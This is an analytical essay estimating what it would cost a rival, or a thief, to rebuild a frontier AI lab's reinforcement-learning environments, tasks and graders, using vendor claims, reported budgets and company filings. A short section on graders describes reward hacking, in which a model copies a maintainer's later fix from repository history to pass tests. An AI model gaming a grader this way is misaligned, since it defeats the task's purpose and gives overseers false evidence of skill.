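# What it would cost to rebuild a frontier AI lab's training environments and graders

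## What an environment and grader suite is, and what replacing it means

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated setting where an AI model practises some kind of work. It might be a folder of code with tools for editing it, or a working imitation of a travel-booking site. A suite is a collection of environments, together with the tasks that models attempt in them and the automatic graders that score each attempt. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI and Anthropic), hold large private suites.

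Labs build some of this material themselves and buy the rest from vendors, companies that sell environments, tasks or expert labour. Very little about the trade is public. Barber and Denain, writing in January 2026 for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs, and concluded that making environments and tasks had become a key bottleneck in improving models. No lab has published an inventory of its suite or a price for it, so the cost of building an equivalent one has to be estimated. That cost is also the most a competitor could save by stealing a suite instead of building it.

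### From prompt to weight update

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts them using scores for the model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a customer product that the company is winding down, summarises the cycle as "sample, grade, update". The training program picks a task and gives its prompt to the model, which makes several separate attempts, or rollouts. A grader scores each one, and the training program then shifts the weights to make the behaviour in the high-scoring rollouts a little more likely. The cycle then repeats with the next task.

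Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its own model this way. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company never trains on the same prompt twice. A developer with that policy uses up tasks as it trains, which is one reason suites have to be large.

In a coding task, the model might be asked to fix a date-handling library that gets leap years wrong and fails one of its tests as a result. The environment is a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds a copy of the library from before the fix. The prompt is the bug report. In the setup that *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes, the model runs shell commands and edits files for up to 200 turns and then submits its work, and the grader runs the project's tests. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, separates these tests into "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail because of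 the bug and should pass once it is fixed, and "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed before and must still pass. The usual scoring rule, which *SWE-World* (2026) states formally, gives 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts and three of them score 1. The pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader scores as successful, is 37.5%. In the simplest version of the method, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score, so the three successes get +0.625 and the five failures get −0.375. These numbers set the direction and size of each rollout's contribution to the weight update. Training uses only the difference between the model's better and worse attempts, with no correct repair written by a person.

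An office task runs through the same loop, but its setting takes far more work to build. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) has 18 application replicas, which are working copies of programs and websites, such as a spreadsheet and a flight and hotel booking site. It is a public benchmark for measuring models, not training them, but it has the same parts as a training environment. Before each attempt, a program resets the booking site to a fixed set of flights, hotels and accounts, adds any records the task needs, opens the site and confirms the starting state. The model gets a screenshot and a prompt, such as a request for several bookings. It clicks or types, receives a new screenshot, and continues until it declares the job finished or runs out of steps.

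The grader reads the stored bookings instead of the screen because a wrong result might look right at a glance. In one attempt, the model ended up with five confirmed bookings, but it had made one of them twice and left another out.

Other graders compare text with a reference answer or have a second model judge the work. OpenAI lists these types alongside plain code and allows any score between 0 and 1, so a grader can give partial credit.

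### What a suite holds

People in the field use the word "environment" loosely. Barber and Denain note that some mean a setting that supports many tasks, while others mean a single container with a single task inside. In *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, counts the tasks and grading rules as parts of the environment. A cost estimate has to use one meaning, or it can count the same item twice. Here, "environment" means only the setting, which consists of the actions open to the model and the software or files they affect. A task is one assignment in that setting, made of a prompt and a grader.

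*STAGE-Claw* (2026) requires each task to have instructions for setting up the environment, a visible prompt, a hidden correct answer and a program that checks the result. Mathematics problems are cheaper because a model can usually attempt them without tools, and so without an environment.

The number of tasks per environment varies widely. Barber and Denain report that a computer-use environment, such as a spreadsheet replica, might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly contains just one. A faithful replica of a complex product can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to build, but each additional task then needs only a new prompt, a few records and a new grader. The recipe in *WebHarbor* (2026) calls for 15 to 20 tasks per copied website, spread over activities such as searching, account management and checkout. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable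 Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, generated about 50 per site. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) averaged 180 per site and gave each task its own random seed, which determines the users, catalogue and messages the model will find on the site.

Code repositories work the other way round. Software can install an existing project and find its test commands with little human help, so the environment costs little to build, but each snapshot with a particular bug usually yields a single task. Coding therefore often has nearly as many environments as tasks, and a quoted price may cover both.

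### Why a task must be neither impossible nor easy

With pass-or-fail grading, if all eight attempts at the leap-year bug fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the group average and every difference is zero. The attempts have used computing time, but the model learns nothing from them. A grader that gives partial credit reduces the problem, because two failures can then earn different scores.

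*DRIFT* (2026) uses the probability of such a wasted group, which is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ for pass rate p and n rollouts. With eight rollouts, that probability is under 1% at a pass rate of 50% and 85% at a pass rate of 2%. At the 2% pass rate, it falls to about 27% with 64 rollouts and about 8% with 128. This fits what people in the industry told Barber and Denain. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula does not explain that ceiling, since only 6% of groups would be wasted at 70% even with eight rollouts. Presumably the computing time is more useful on harder tasks.

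Experiments support this, though they used small models and mostly mathematics problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained three maths models on problems of different difficulty. Training on problems that the model solved some of the time gave the best average results, but beat the full mixture by a point or less. Training only on the hard problems lowered the averages by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving to somewhat harder problems partway through training improved results, but a second increase in difficulty worsened them.

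A pass rate therefore depends on both the task and the model. The same bug may be impossible for one lab's model to fix and easy for another's, and a task that is useful in March may be useless by June because the model has mastered it. A suite is partly a collection of existing tasks and partly a continuing supply of new ones, and a rival needs tasks that suit its current model.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

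Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the task intended. In the leap-year example, if the sandbox contains the project's later history, the model can look up the maintainers' eventual fix and copy it. The tests pass, the score is 1, and training then reinforces the habit of looking things up. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned robustness to reward hacking more consistently than any other quality, and one vendor's founder told them that it takes "many many iterations". Some of that work is small training runs in a single environment, which expose the loopholes a model will exploit, as Brown explains in the Sequoia Capital episode.

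Graders also fail honest attempts. Chae and colleagues had a coding model copy 149 websites and write tasks and graders for them. One task is to find the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio, on a copy of an apartment-listing site. The grader gets the expected answer by querying the copy's database. Four graduate students checked a small sample and judged 90% of the tasks workable but only 76% of the graders correct. Most often, a reset had refilled the database with different data, so the expected answer no longer matched the site. The team says that rerunning the checking programs reliably catches such errors, but somebody still has to build and run that step.

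Careful builders check much more. *STAGE-Claw* has an automated checker that builds every environment twice from scratch and compares the results. *AREX-2* (2026) admits an environment only if a known solution runs, earns a score and leaves room for improvement. Shen and colleagues also give their graders wrong solutions to confirm that the graders reject them. A count of tasks is of little use unless we know how many would pass such checks.

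### Three meanings of "cost"

Historical cost is what the original owner spent, including on work that failed or has since become obsolete. Replacement cost is what it would cost today to build something that does the same job, even if it isn't an exact copy. Avoided cost is the part of the replacement cost that a thief no longer has to pay.

An invented example shows how much a suite's original cost, its replacement cost and its value to a thief can differ. Over two years, a lab buys 15 application replicas and 1,500 tasks. Five of the replicas imitate software that nobody uses any more, and 500 of the tasks have turned out to be hackable or become too easy. Better coding tools have also made replicas and tasks cheaper to build. A thief copies everything, but 300 of the 1,000 good tasks don't suit its model, and it has to adapt the rest to its own training system.

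| Invented figures | Owner's historical cost | Replacement cost today | What the thief still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 15 × $100,000 = $1.5m | 10 × $60,000 = $0.6m | nothing |
| Tasks | 1,500 × $1,000 = $1.5m | 1,000 × $800 = $0.8m | 300 × $800 = $0.24m |
| Checking and staff | $0.5m | $0.3m | $0.2m |
| Total | $3.5m | $1.7m | $0.44m |

The avoided cost is $1.7m minus $0.44m, or $1.26m, a little over a third of what the owner spent. A headline about a lab's annual budget for environments is evidence of historical cost, and using that figure as the value of a theft would overstate the value nearly threefold in this example.

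Replacement can also cost more than the original did. A company with a popular product can turn its users' sessions into training tasks at little extra expense, but a competitor without that product would have to pay people to invent equivalents.

### The rival and the bill

The rival is assumed to have ample money, its own computing power and a working reinforcement-learning system, but not this suite. The replacement cost therefore excludes expensive infrastructure such as the system described in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in each of several computing clusters. The assumption also excludes weaker competitors, for whom the suite might be worth less. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs often prefer to train models directly on good examples, because large reinforcement-learning systems are hard to get working.

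For this rival, the cost of rebuilding is the number of environments times the price per environment, plus the number of tasks times the price per task, plus the costs of checking, staff and delay.

Several of these terms overlap. Vendors often sell environments and tasks together, and their price includes their own quality control, so an estimate that uses the full price should not count those checks again. The rival would still want to run its own checks, because a vendor cannot know the pass rate of the rival's model in advance. Staff means the people at the rival who decide what to commission, manage the vendors and reject bad work, plus the engineers who connect each delivery to the training system.

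Delay is hard to add to the other costs because it is measured in months, not dollars. A rival can pay more vendors to work in parallel, but the interviewees described managing task writers and maintaining quality as the main obstacle to growth, and extra money only partly removes that obstacle.

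## Three views of what a rebuild would cost

Nobody has published a price for rebuilding a suite of environments and graders, but people who argue about training tasks hold three views of the cost. Some think it is large and growing, because a good task is worth thousands of dollars. Others think it would be small compared with what a rich rival spends on computing. A third group thinks money is the wrong measure, because few people can tell a good task from a bad one. Many of the people making these arguments sell environments or have invested in companies that do.

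### Thousands of dollars per task

The fullest argument that a rebuild would be expensive comes from the founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco vendor that specialises in software engineering tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted in August 2025 that labs would soon spend "a few thousand dollars per task" on training their flagship models. With a fixed budget, a lab can pay engineers to write a few tasks by hand, or it can generate many tasks with a program, which will be more alike and teach the model less. The more computing each task uses in training, the more a lab loses by training on a poor one, so they estimate that computing cost.

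They begin with the length of a rollout in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems that was already over a year old, a rollout was about 20,000 tokens. In Mechanize's experience, rollouts on frontier tasks averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed lengths growing about fivefold a year, so the three extended that growth by one year and got 500,000.

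They priced tokens at $15 per million, which is what the developer xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model. They reasoned that a lab could sell the same computing power to customers at that price, so using it for training costs the lab that revenue. They assumed 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and five uses of each task across research and production runs.

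| | August 2025 | Forecast for about August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per rollout | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per rollout at $15 per million tokens | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Cost per training run with 64 rollouts | $96 | $480 |
| Compute over five uses | $480 | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues spell out only the right-hand column. Applying the same multipliers to 100,000 tokens gives $480, which is consistent with their statement that spending much less than about $500 per task was already inefficient. The fivefold rise comes entirely from the assumption that rollouts would get longer.

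The $2,400 was therefore a forecast for a year later. Barber and Denain quoted it in January 2026 as Mechanize's estimate of what labs spend on compute per task, in the present tense. On Mechanize's own growth rate, the figure would have reached only about $940 by then. (Mechanize's chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, previously co-founded Epoch AI, which published the Barber and Denain article, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes.)

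The forecast also depends on the number of uses. A developer that follows Cursor's rule of never training on the same prompt twice would be closer to one use than five, which would bring the $2,400 back towards $480.

In a 2026 talk published by Sequoia Capital as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, described training GLM 4.7, an openly available Chinese model, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute. That is about $280 per task. As a rough check, it is lower than the $480 that Mechanize forecast for one run, but fairly close. Foody didn't give the number of rollouts or the price of the compute, and a frontier lab's own model might cost more to run.

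Erdil and colleagues argue that tasks and compute are complements, so a lab that skimps on one wastes much of the other. Paying $100 for a task that will use $2,400 of compute would be "like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari". This is a good argument against very cheap tasks and for spending more per task as compute per task rises, but it doesn't establish what the ratio between them should be. Suppose a lab always spends a tenth as much on a task as on its compute. If compute per task rose fivefold to $2,400, the lab's price per task would also rise fivefold, but only to $240, while Mechanize's logic suggests thousands.

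Foody adds a reason why the price might stay high even as AI gets better at building things. A model can help populate an environment, but a lab trying to improve its best model can't rely on that model to write the criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of them right, he said, and graders that noisy are useless for training. He said a weaker model, however, can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. That would help a rival that is some way behind.

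Other vendors also expect tasks to become more demanding. Jerry Wu, whose nine-person company Halluminate builds simulated finance work, told Inc. Russia that environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. That would be roughly a three- to fourfold rise each year. Mechanize told job applicants that its tasks would become complex enough to need teams of engineers, but that AI was already automating part of the work. If complexity quadruples and automation makes engineers four times as productive, the price of a task stays the same.

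All of these people gain if labs believe that cheap tasks are wasteful. The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs. A year later Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize's people and technology, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026. Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune months earlier, according to Lazarus (2026), *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. These interests don't make the arithmetic wrong, but they are a reason to look for estimates from people with no financial stake.

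### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a similar argument about two weeks after Mechanize, apparently without having seen theirs. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he suggested that spending on each environment could reasonably be of the same order of magnitude as the cost of the compute used to train on it. He was mostly discussing coding, where one environment usually holds one task. He guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a hard coding task might need 100 to 1,000 of them, which gives $10 to $1,000 of compute per task.

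When a reader pointed him to the Mechanize essay, Greenblatt agreed with its direction, but he thought its estimate of what labs would spend on the average environment within a year was too high by "maybe 10x or more".

A commenter called jsd worked out that the two calculations differ in the cost of a rollout, which is $7.50 for Mechanize and at most $1 for Greenblatt. Mechanize's total of 320 rollouts (64 rollouts times five uses) is well inside Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt gave two reasons for his lower figure. First, labs also train on many smaller tasks, and on most tasks the model doesn't write huge amounts of reasoning. Second, the price that customers pay could easily be three times the actual cost of compute. Removing a threefold markup alone reduces the cost from $7.50 to $2.50 per rollout, and from $2,400 to $800 for all 320. Greenblatt accepted that these adjustments leave a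 much smaller gap for the hardest coding tasks.

He also doubted that labs would spend as much on environments as on reinforcement-learning compute. He expected them to spend about a tenth as much, because they have an established industrial process for buying more compute and no equivalent for buying good environments quickly. If a lab spends $1 billion on reinforcement-learning compute and each task uses $2,400 of it over its life, the lab would need about 417,000 tasks. Those tasks would cost $1 billion if the lab matched its compute spending, but $100 million at Greenblatt's ratio.

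Another reader of the Redwood Research post thought Greenblatt's compute figure was too low by one or two orders of magnitude. The reader assumed about 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each, or 10,000 rollouts per task. That count would be right if a lab reused the same task at every step. If each step uses new tasks, the 10,000 rollouts are spread over many tasks, and the cost per task falls back towards Greenblatt's range.

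The year that Mechanize's forecast covered is now over. Interviewees told Barber and Denain in January 2026 that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and Foody gave $2,000 as an example of what a customer might offer for legal tasks. So labs probably do pay something like Mechanize's price for some tasks, which Greenblatt had said he found more plausible than the typical environment being very expensive. Neither Foody nor Barber and Denain give an average, so the typical price remains uncertain.

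### Small change beside the compute bill

Barber and Denain concluded that "compute spending will still dwarf RL environment spending". They compared the more than $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The first figure is about 5% of the second, though the comparison mixes two companies, and Anthropic is the smaller one.

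Greenblatt had used the same proportion. He thought it would not be crazy for a lab to put a twentieth of its total spending into environments. By his rough figures for 2025, that would be $1.5 billion at OpenAI and $300 million at Anthropic. Even Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, wrote in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that compute dominates the expense of training, so labs could scale up reinforcement learning to match the rest of their training without raising total costs much.

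The other part of this case is that environments are for sale. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling them. They think Anthropic buys from many of these companies to make environments a cheaper commodity, with the vendors' investors covering part of the cost. They also believe the vendor Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

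ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* puts American vendors' sales to Chinese labs at roughly half a billion dollars, but it doesn't give the period, and only part of the total is for environments. Some Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because the American purchases are evidence that the products work. This saves them money on bad environments as well as good ones. Once a vendor has built an environment, selling another copy costs almost nothing, and the environment loses value as models improve, so the vendor has a strong reason to sell it widely and soon.

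Vendors promote ready-made datasets. Foody said that Mercor had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in datasets that it sells to multiple customers, because it makes little sense for ten labs to build the same thing. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales page, promises delivery "within weeks rather than quarters".

The blogger andersonbcdefg argues in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that environment prices will fall. Once models have a skill, they can produce unlimited cheap practice material for it, so an environment that teaches the skill becomes close to worthless. Easy targets such as shopping sites already have replicas, unemployed programmers with AI coding tools are crowding into the market, and open projects give environments away. The blogger has contributed to one of those open projects and was warning would-be founders, but falling prices would help a rival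 that is buying environments.

I give this argument less weight for a lab's most distinctive material. Kourabi and Patel say that most of the smaller environment companies supply labs under exclusive contracts, and Foody described teams at Mercor that work only for one critical customer. Labs also build environments in-house, partly to keep their priorities secret. A rival with money can't buy this material, though it can commission its own versions.

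The bill is also small only for a company with a frontier lab's compute budget. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A suite that costs 5% of a frontier lab's compute budget would cost half the budget of a company with a tenth as much. The rival assumed here has a larger budget than that, but many real rivals don't.

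### Why money may be the wrong measure

*RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing, states this view most directly: "Code is rarely the constraint; judgment, data quality, and research velocity are." The hard part is deciding what counts as success when a task has several good answers or an attempt gets only part of the way. On this account, that gets harder as models improve, so a suite of tasks starts going out of date as soon as it is delivered, and the value lies in the team that can keep replacing the tasks.

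*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the training side. Reinforcement learning can start from a weak signal and improve on it surprisingly quickly, so getting a model started is rarely the problem. More often, the environments lack variety or have loopholes, or the graders make errors. Spending more doesn't automatically fix any of these. If a vendor's graders wrongly fail a quarter of honest attempts, buying ten times as many tasks from that vendor mostly produces ten times as many wrong scores.

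This fits the complaints about quality control that Barber and Denain heard. One founder told them that the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of adding tasks of good enough quality. bayesiansapien (2026), summarising the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports second-hand that Chinese labs often find the data they buy poor and have their researchers spend meaningful time building environments. This fits with Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which observes that China has no full-fledged industry of data vendors to supply its labs.

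The obvious objection is that companies can pay for scarce people too. Google's reported offer for Mechanize comes to more than $40 million for each of its roughly 35 staff, although the deal was not final and would also cover technology. If a company can buy a team like that, scarcity raises the cost of a rebuild, but that cost can still be measured in money. Judgement also spreads between companies. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic sometimes gives new vendors tips on building environments, and ChinaTalk points out that a vendor under an exclusive contract can still avoid repeating its mistakes when it builds something similar for a competitor.

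Money can't easily speed up a rebuild. Lawfare argues that making good training data takes institutional knowledge as well as compute, and a company builds up that knowledge by doing the work. I find the scarcity argument most convincing as a claim about time. A rival could probably hire or contract the people it needs, but it would take a while to learn which of them were good.

The people who hold this view also have a financial interest in it. Wing promotes the idea that research-heavy environment companies will win, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists Wing among the investors in one such company. The founders in Barber and Denain's interviews sell the quality control that they describe as scarce.

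### What would settle it

Much of the disagreement is about facts that only the labs know, the most basic being how much they have already spent. Wing estimated in January 2026 that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments and would increase that three- to fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with reported talks about spending more than $1 billion.

The total cost depends on both the price per task and the number of tasks. Greenblatt pointed out that $1 billion buys 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Tasks could be expensive and the total still modest if labs need fairly few of them, but not if they need millions.

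Whether scarcity is a real obstacle depends on labour and time. A rich rival can buy the tasks it needs if vendors can double their output in a few months without letting bad tasks through, but otherwise it might still be a year behind.

A thief would avoid part of this cost. A stolen suite comes with finished graders, which contain a good deal of other people's judgement, but the thief would still need people to write next year's tasks. The one public case gives little indication of what a stolen suite is worth. After hackers claimed to have stolen data from Mercor in March 2026, someone allegedly offered it for sale at $1 million. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, compared this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day, but outsiders don't know how much of the stolen material was training data.

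## What laboratories are reported to spend

Nobody outside the labs knows how much they have spent on environments and tasks, but four reported figures range from tens of millions of dollars a year to $8 billion. Three originated with The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry.

In September 2025, The Information published an article by Stephanie Palazzolo about training models for office work. It reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It also reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion on human experts and environments together in 2025, and $8 billion in 2030. Barber and Denain repeat the Anthropic figure, credit it to The Information and also describe the spending as "discussed".

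The third is Wing VC's January 2026 estimate that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year and that this spending is growing three- to fivefold. The estimate covers only vendors of coding and computer-use environments.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* repeats a forecast from The Information that OpenAI would spend $500 million on training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade.

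| Buyer and amount | What the money buys | Period | Status | First publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over $1bn | Environments | Year from September 2025 | Discussed | The Information, September 2025 |
| Anthropic, tens of millions a year, growing 3–5× | Environments from coding and computer-use vendors | 2025, growing into 2026 | Investor's estimate | Wing VC, January 2026 |
| OpenAI, about $1bn, rising to $8bn | Human experts and environments | 2025 and 2030 | Forecast | The Information, September 2025 |
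| OpenAI, about $500m, falling to $200m | Training data | 2024 and late 2020s | Forecast | The Information, autumn 2024, relayed by PC Gamer |

No lab has confirmed any of these amounts. Only Wing's figure is for money already being spent, and Wing did not explain how it arrived at that figure.

### The $500 million forecast is the oldest

The $500 million estimate is about a year older than the $1 billion one, though it looks newer because PC Gamer presents it as news. Siegler discussed the same documents in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, soon after OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, and gave the same projected losses of $14 billion in 2026 and $44 billion through 2028. He described the $14 billion as nearly triple "this year's expected loss", which must refer to 2024 because Fortune (2024) had reported that September that OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion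 that year.

PC Gamer gives an estimate of $4 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but TechSpot reports that the company took in $13.07 billion that year. PC Gamer's figure is closer to OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion.

With the dates corrected, OpenAI's forecasts went up. In autumn 2024 it expected to spend $200 million a year on training data by the end of the decade. A year later it expected to spend $8 billion on experts and environments in 2030, 40 times as much. The two categories may not match exactly, but OpenAI probably made the first forecast before it was planning to buy environments in quantity, since that forecast dates from about the time of o1, the model that Barber and Denain credit with starting the current wave of reinforcement learning. Because the later forecast is higher, there is little need for the explanation PC Gamer raised for a falling budget, a move towards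 AI-generated training data.

OpenAI's 2025 forecast of $8 billion for 2030 is weak evidence about 2030, because it could go out of date as quickly as the company's cash burn forecast did. At the start of 2025 OpenAI expected to burn $11 billion of cash in 2028, and by the third quarter it expected to burn $47 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). The $1 billion for 2025 is much better evidence, because most of that year had passed when The Information published it.

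### Tens of millions or a billion

The two figures for Anthropic are harder to reconcile because both concern environments and their periods overlap. If "tens of millions" means $20 million to $90 million, Wing's growth rate gives $60 million to $450 million in 2026. Even the top of that range is less than half of what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending.

The figures differ partly because they include different things. Wing added up purchases from vendors in two fields. The Information's figure covers environments in general and may include work that Anthropic does itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" lately. Labs that build their own environments avoid paying a vendor's margin, and in some fields, such as AI research, they know the work better than any vendor. The cost of their engineers is part of payroll, so an investor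 counting vendor contracts will miss it.

Labs also work with companies whose software they want their models to use. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. They think the partners probably help create environments or tasks. Nobody has published a price for that help, and a rival without such partners would have to pay for a substitute.

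The other part of the gap is the difference between planned and actual spending. Barber and Denain's interviewees said vendor contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and one researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. To spend $1 billion in a year, a lab would need 250 contracts at once if each were worth $1 million a quarter, or 50 if each were worth $5 million. Spending that much would have been a very large increase over the contracts vendors were describing in January 2026.

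The supply of good tasks also limits what a lab can spend. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi, who read its share prospectus. If it spent much less than $1 billion on environments, the more likely reason is that too few passed its checks, not that it lacked the money, since vendors say it is hard to grow without losing quality.

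Wing's growth rate may have been too low. Fleet, a startup that sells copies of popular business applications for training, went from $1 million of annualised revenue in late 2025 to more than $60 million in 2026, a person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information. One fast-growing startup can't represent the whole market, but Fleet's revenue grew about sixtyfold, compared with Wing's fivefold rate. Wing's estimate is also the lowest of the four, even though Wing invests in this industry and would gain from a large estimate.

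A reasonable estimate is that Anthropic spent a few hundred million dollars buying environments in 2026, or up to $1 billion if the plans went ahead in full.

These are annual amounts, and a suite builds up over several years, but the difference is small here because, according to Wing, Anthropic signed its contracts with these vendors in 2025. On Wing's numbers, two years of buying would total $80 million to $540 million. If Anthropic spent the discussed budget, the total would be somewhat over $1 billion. Both totals are historical costs and include tasks that Anthropic's models have since outgrown. They also include a little spending on benchmarks, which were never meant for training. An employee at one environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

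### What Anthropic's accounts allow

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, includes a prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The total costs it reports are an upper limit on what Anthropic can have spent on environments. An amendment in early November added third-quarter figures (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

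*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists Anthropic's three main costs as running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. It gives no separate figure for data or environments. Purchases of environments would presumably fall under research and development, where most of the money is spent on compute.

The limit therefore has to be calculated by subtracting compute from the total cost of running the business, which is revenue plus the operating loss. Revenue and compute for the two half-years come from Tom's Hardware, and the operating losses from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The nine-month figures come from Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026).

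| Anthropic, $ billions | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| Total operating cost | 3.30 | 16.98 | 34.5 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 18.8 |
| Everything else | 0.97 | 8.03 | 15.7 |

The tightest limit on environment spending comes from the first half of 2025, when all of Anthropic's costs apart from compute, including staff pay, came to less than $1 billion. Spending of tens of millions a year on environments fits easily within that total. The budget of $1 billion a year that Anthropic was considering that September would have equalled more than half of its non-compute costs at that pace.

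The limit then rose very fast. Growth rates reported by Periodista Digital imply that non-compute costs were a little over $3 billion for the first nine months of 2025. By the first half of 2026 they were running at about $16 billion a year, and $1 billion would have been only 6% of that.

Much of the $8.03 billion clearly went on other things. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports sales, marketing and partnership costs of $3.17 billion for the half-year, mostly fees to cloud companies that resell Claude. Subtracting that leaves $4.86 billion. The sales line seems to include compute for free users of Claude, so this subtraction would remove that compute twice. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million. Adding back up to that amount gives a range of roughly $4.9 billion to $5.5 billion.

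That range has to cover pay and shares for Anthropic's staff, who numbered about 5,300 by the end of September, as well as lawyers, offices, administration and any data or environments the company bought. The main unknown is the average cost of an employee. If it was $1 million a year including shares, staff would cost about $2.7 billion for the half-year, leaving $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion. At $1.5 million, staff would cost about $4 billion, leaving $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion. Both averages are invented to show how much the remainder depends on them. In either case, the remainder could include $500 million for environments, which is six months of the $1 billion budget, or only $50 million.

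Anthropic's third-quarter figures don't narrow the estimate. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the change to the cost of renting extra computing capacity at short notice. Periodista Digital also attributes it to $2 billion of non-cash charges. Costs other than compute were about $7.6 billion for the quarter, almost as much as in the whole first half, but the non-cash charges probably account for some of the increase.

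The accounts are more useful for comparing environments with compute, because both figures can now come from the same company. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Replacing the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 gives about $13.9 billion for the 12 months to June 2026, which covers most of the period of the discussed $1 billion budget for environments. That budget would be about 7% of Anthropic's compute bill. Greenblatt thought a lab might sensibly put a twentieth of its total spending into environments, which would be about $1.7 billion a year at Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, more than the largest reported budget.

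OpenAI's accounts provide a second, less official check. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that the journalist Ed Zitron made them public and the Financial Times verified them. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, its main compute supplier. The other $8.6 billion covered staff, other suppliers and data. If OpenAI did spend $1 billion on experts and environments, that was about 5% of its research and development spending and 12% of the part that didn't go to Microsoft.

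The 2024 forecast of $500 million is a similar proportion, about 6% of the $7.81 billion OpenAI spent on research and development that year. If both forecasts were roughly right, spending on data doubled in a year while the research budget grew slightly faster.

### What the vendors take in

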